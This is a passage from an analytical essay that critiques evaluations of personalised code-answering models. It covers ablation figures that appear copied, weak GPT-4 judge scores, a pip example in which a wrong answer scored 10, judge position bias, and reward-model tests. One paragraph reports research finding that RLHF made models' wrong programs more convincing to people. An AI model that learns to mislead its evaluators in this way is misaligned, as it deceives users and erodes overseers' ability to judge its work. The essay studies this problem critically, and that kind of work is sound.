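| Without the content score | 21.56 | 82.54 | 64.22 |

Removing the integration stage lowers BLEU by 8.24 points, three-quarters of the gain over the base model. But this ablation removes both the ranking loss and a second round of fine-tuning on the most popular answers. The first stage uses only accepted answers with more than 100 votes, so a model without integration was probably trained on far fewer of the site's answers. Training on more answers could explain much of the BLEU gain, even without the ranking loss.

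The row without the vote score has a more serious problem. Its BERTScore and both of its CodeBERTScore figures (78.06, 53.79 and 49.87) are identical to those of GPT-NeoX, an unrelated 20-billion-parameter model in the main comparison. Three matches to two decimal places are very unlikely to be a coincidence, so somebody probably copied the wrong numbers. The figures are also implausible, because if they were right, removing one of the three scores would hurt performance more than removing all three along with the second fine-tuning. This row is the only support for Yang and colleagues' conclusion that votes matter much more for code than for text.

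Each score seems to improve BLEU a little, with the bias score adding the least, at 0.70 points. This fits the fact that the bias score ranks answers in the same order as the vote score. The papers report no repeated training runs, so a difference this small could be due to chance.

The ALMupQA and MupPCQA papers report identical figures in the main comparison, the comparison with examples and the ablations, so the results can't show which method combines viewpoints better. Yet Yang and colleagues describe different procedures. They add the scores together in ALMupQA but keep them apart in MupPCQA, and they name a different reward model for the content scores in each paper. Two such different procedures would not produce the same 42 figures in an ablation table. At most one of the descriptions can match the experiment, and we can't tell from the papers which one.

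### Scores from a model judge

A model judge can give a high score to a good answer that shares no wording with the reference. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 rate responses from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. The ALMupQA paper reports average scores of 7.54 for their method, 7.51 for GPT-3.5 and 7.43 for Code Llama.

These gaps are much smaller than the gaps in BLEU. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 and the models' ratings were independent, it would take about 20,000 questions for a gap of 0.03 to be twice its standard error, and about 1,500 for a gap of 0.11. The papers give neither the number of test questions nor the spread of the ratings. The MupPCQA paper leaves out the averages and instead reports that MupPCQA received the top score of 10 more often than the other two.

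The papers also differ on what GPT-4 was given. The ALMupQA paper includes a standard answer, while the prompt printed in the MupPCQA paper contains only the question and two responses. If GPT-4 was given a standard answer, it might also have favored responses that resembled it.

Yang and colleagues then checked whether the overlap measures agree with the judge. Most of the correlations were positive, and they concluded that accuracy and preference are not in conflict. But the axis of their plot runs only from −0.15 to 0.15, so the correlations are very weak, and a response's similarity to the reference barely predicts how GPT-4 will rate it.

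### The pip example

The papers' own showcase example shows how a judge can go wrong. The asker wants to use pip, the standard tool for installing Python libraries, to reinstall a broken library in one step. The asker explains that `pip install -U` does nothing because the broken copy is already the newest version.

| Model | Main recommendation | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| MupPCQA | `--upgrade` | 10 |
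| Code Llama | `--force-reinstall`, with `--upgrade` as an alternative | 8 |

According to pip's documentation, `-U` is the short form of `--upgrade`, so MupPCQA recommended the same command that the asker had ruled out. It also suggested setting `--upgrade-strategy` to `latest`, but the documentation lists only two settings, `eager` and `only-if-needed`. Code Llama's option, `--force-reinstall`, is correct. According to pip's *Options that control the installation process*, it removes and reinstalls a library even when the installed version is the one pip would choose anyway.

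Yang and colleagues agree with GPT-4's scores and list the question among the method's successes. They praise MupPCQA's response for its detail and accuracy. They also write that both responses explain the force-reinstall option, but MupPCQA's response doesn't mention it. They attribute the method's failures partly to vague questions, although one of the failures is a clear question about how to check whether a string starts with "hello".

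Running the commands would have exposed the mistake. A test could damage one file of an up-to-date library, run the recommended command and check whether the file is restored. MupPCQA's first command would leave the file damaged. Such a test can also be too strict. Code Llama's example, as printed, is missing some hyphens and would also fail, although its explanation names the option correctly. A reader could easily fix the hyphens but would still have the original problem after following MupPCQA's response.

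An execution test covers only the behavior it checks, not the answer's explanation, and it can't determine which behavior is right when users disagree about what a command should do. For example, when a newer version of a library exists, pip's `--force-reinstall` installs that version instead of restoring the old one. The developers of pip surveyed users about this, and 88 wanted to keep the same version while 82 wanted the upgrade.

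### How reliable newer judges are

Judges newer than GPT-4 have also had problems. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, asked 13 models to judge pairs of Python solutions to the same problem. The solutions differed in their amount of commenting, division into functions, readability or efficiency. The researchers then swapped the order of the solutions and asked again.

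When shown each pair of answers in both orders, GPT-5 mini chose the same answer both times in 63% of cases, Gemini 3 Flash in 55% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, compared with 50% expected from random choice. Prometheus, an open model built for judging, never chose the same answer twice, so it was responding entirely to position. Yang and colleagues instructed GPT-4 not to let the order affect its scores, but this does not replace running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results.

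The models also had trouble matching a preference to the code that satisfies it. GPT-5 mini's choice between two descriptions, such as "minimal commenting" and "extensive commenting", matched its choice between the corresponding pieces of code only 25% of the time. A judge's description of its criteria may therefore not predict its scores well. The strongest models of late 2026 may do better on both tests.

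### Preference and correctness

Human judges can miss errors too. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, found incorrect information in 52% of the answers that the free version of ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, gave to 517 Stack Overflow questions. In a separate test, 12 programmers compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones and could look things up and run the code. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of those preferred answers were wrong.

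The 77% partly reflects how many wrong answers the programmers saw, so it doesn't mean errors attracted them. Ten of the 12 named correctness as a main reason for their choices, and on average they rated the human answers as more correct. But they missed the errors in 39% of the incorrect answers. They explained that ChatGPT's answers were thorough, well organised and easy to read. Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between missing an error and knowing less about the topic.

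Today's models make far fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5 did, so these rates are out of date. But in preference training, a reward model still learns to favor whatever persuades the people who supply its data. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this and found that after RLHF, people approved of a model's answers more often, although the answers were not more correct. On programming tasks, the share of programs that people judged wrongly rose from 31.3% to 45.7% because training had made the wrong programs more convincing.

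*Human-Aligned Enhancement of Programming Answers with LLMs Guided by User Feedback* (2026) presents a tool that revises Stack Overflow answers in response to readers' comments. Developers rated the revised answers higher for clarity and coverage than for technical precision, and the paper concludes that developers care about clarity and coverage, not just correct code. But the ratings may only show that the tool was better at clarity and coverage than at precision. To find out what matters most to developers, a study would need to have them choose between a clear answer with an error and a correct one that is hard to follow.

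*SWE-IF* (2025) scored 31 models on how often their code worked and how well they followed instructions about things other than the code's function. The two scores together predicted people's preferences substantially better than either did alone.

People also agree fairly well when they can run the code. On the platform *BigCodeArena* (2025), users try out programs from two models and then vote between the responses. Two experts ran the programs from 470 of these conversations and cast their own votes without seeing the users' votes. One expert agreed with the users 80% of the time and the other 86%, and the experts agreed with each other 83% of the time.

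Agreement is much lower when both programs work. Mokhova and colleagues recruited 73 experts and had three of them rate each of 2,944 pairs of solutions on a six-point scale, from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other. Two experts' ratings of the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average, compared with 1.94 points if they had chosen ratings at random. On commenting, the experts differed by 1.93 points, so one expert's rating barely helped predict another's.

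The two studies used different tasks and scales, but together they suggest that programmers agree much more about whether code works than about style. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) similarly separates preferences with a best answer that a test can verify, such as correctness and security, from preferences without one, such as conciseness. A single score works reasonably well for the first kind, but for the second, experts disagree so much that an average describes hardly any of them.

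Even so, some of this disagreement may come from people's circumstances. Mokhova and colleagues surveyed 25 software engineers, who reported that company and project requirements affect how much they value comments and the other qualities.

Average figures can hide failure on individual cases. GPT-5 mini's ratings had nearly the same overall distribution as the experts' ratings, but on a typical pair its rating was 1.85 points away from the experts' average. Two experts typically differed by 1.74 points. The model did worse than comparing these two figures suggests, because a rating is normally closer to an average than to one other person's rating.

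### Users who were not in the training data

If a method is meant to serve new users, researchers have to test it on people whose choices were not in the training data, so they have to divide the data by person. If they divide it by comparison, the same people end up in both the training and test sets, and a personalised model can do well just by memorising their preferences. The InstructGPT evaluation met this requirement by including a separate group of contractors who had produced none of the training data.

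The MupPCQA experiments include no such test. Researchers couldn't run one on the votes, which don't identify the voters, but they could run one on the acceptance marks. They would set aside every question from a sample of askers and measure how often a model predicts which answer each of them accepted. The result would still depend on what those askers happened to read.

A system can also adapt to new users who state what they want, if its reward model responds to the statement. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested whether reward models do this, using 1,097 items. For each item, language models wrote four responses that differed in formality, length, technical level, objectivity and structure, and a request to suit each response. One item pairs a short, formal definition of armed robbery with a request for a precise legal definition, and a chatty explanation with a request for a talk to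 teenagers. Each request comes in three wordings.

| Reward model | Better of two responses | Best of four responses | Same ranking for all three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 25% | 0.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters, ranking all four at once | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |

Of the 24 setups tested, Skywork-Reward-V2 was the most accurate at choosing between two responses and Qwen3 at choosing among four, although some others ranked responses more consistently. None of the 24 used a leading closed model. The much larger Qwen3 was no more accurate than the small, specially trained reward model, and its rankings changed far more when the wording changed. Choosing among four responses is closer to the situation on a programming site, and even the best setup was wrong half the time on that task.

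DPO models did especially badly as reward models. Zhou and Li compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B on how often they chose the better of two responses. The version trained as an explicit reward model did so 62.7% of the time, and the DPO version 55.4%. Results were also lower on mathematics and programming than on ordinary conversation. Zhou and Li suggest this is because answers to mathematics and programming questions leave less room for differences in style.

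RMGAP measures whether a reward model follows a stated preference, which is easier than working out what an unfamiliar person wants. The requests and responses are synthetic and vary only in style, so the scores don't measure how well a reward model handles software versions or a ban on installing libraries. The labels for which response suited each request also came from language models. Zhou and Li checked a fifth of the items by hand, but real users might sometimes have chosen differently.

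### A test of both user fit and currency

A better experiment would measure whether a response works for a particular user and whether that user likes it, and would report the two results separately. It could work as follows:

1. Recruit programmers with different software versions, restrictions and tastes, and keep some of them out of the training data entirely.
2. Choose questions whose correct answer depends on the version, including some changes that came after the model's training data ended. Add questions whose answer has never changed, to catch a model that modernises everything.
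3. Run each response on the user's own version, and count failures and deprecation warnings separately.
4. Show the user pairs of responses that passed, in random order and without naming the models. Let the user run the code and declare a tie, and repeat some pairs later to see how consistent the choices are.

Step 3 uses execution rather than an answer's date because, as Zhang and colleagues found, many answers are already outdated when somebody posts them.

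The running example shows why one number is not enough to measure success. Suppose the test has three users. One uses Python 2 and one uses Python 3, and neither can install libraries. The third uses Python 3, has `requests` installed and prefers it.

| What the model does | Users whose code runs | Users who get their favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives `urllib.urlopen` | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Always gives `urllib.request` | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
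| Always gives `requests` | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Matches the user's version | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Matches the user's version and taste | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The first three models would score equally on a test of preference alone, although the second gives working code to twice as many people, and the last two would score equally on a test of execution alone.

The choice of baselines matters as much as the choice of measures. A new method should beat its own base model when the prompt states the user's version and restrictions, the same model after plain fine-tuning on the same answers, and the same model after pooled preference training. The first comparison would show whether the training was necessary, and the other two would show whether the way of combining preferences made any difference.

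Measuring a win rate reliably takes a lot of people. With 400 independent comparisons, a win rate of 55% is only two standard errors above an even split. One person's choices are not independent of each other, so 40 programmers making ten comparisons each would probably be too few.
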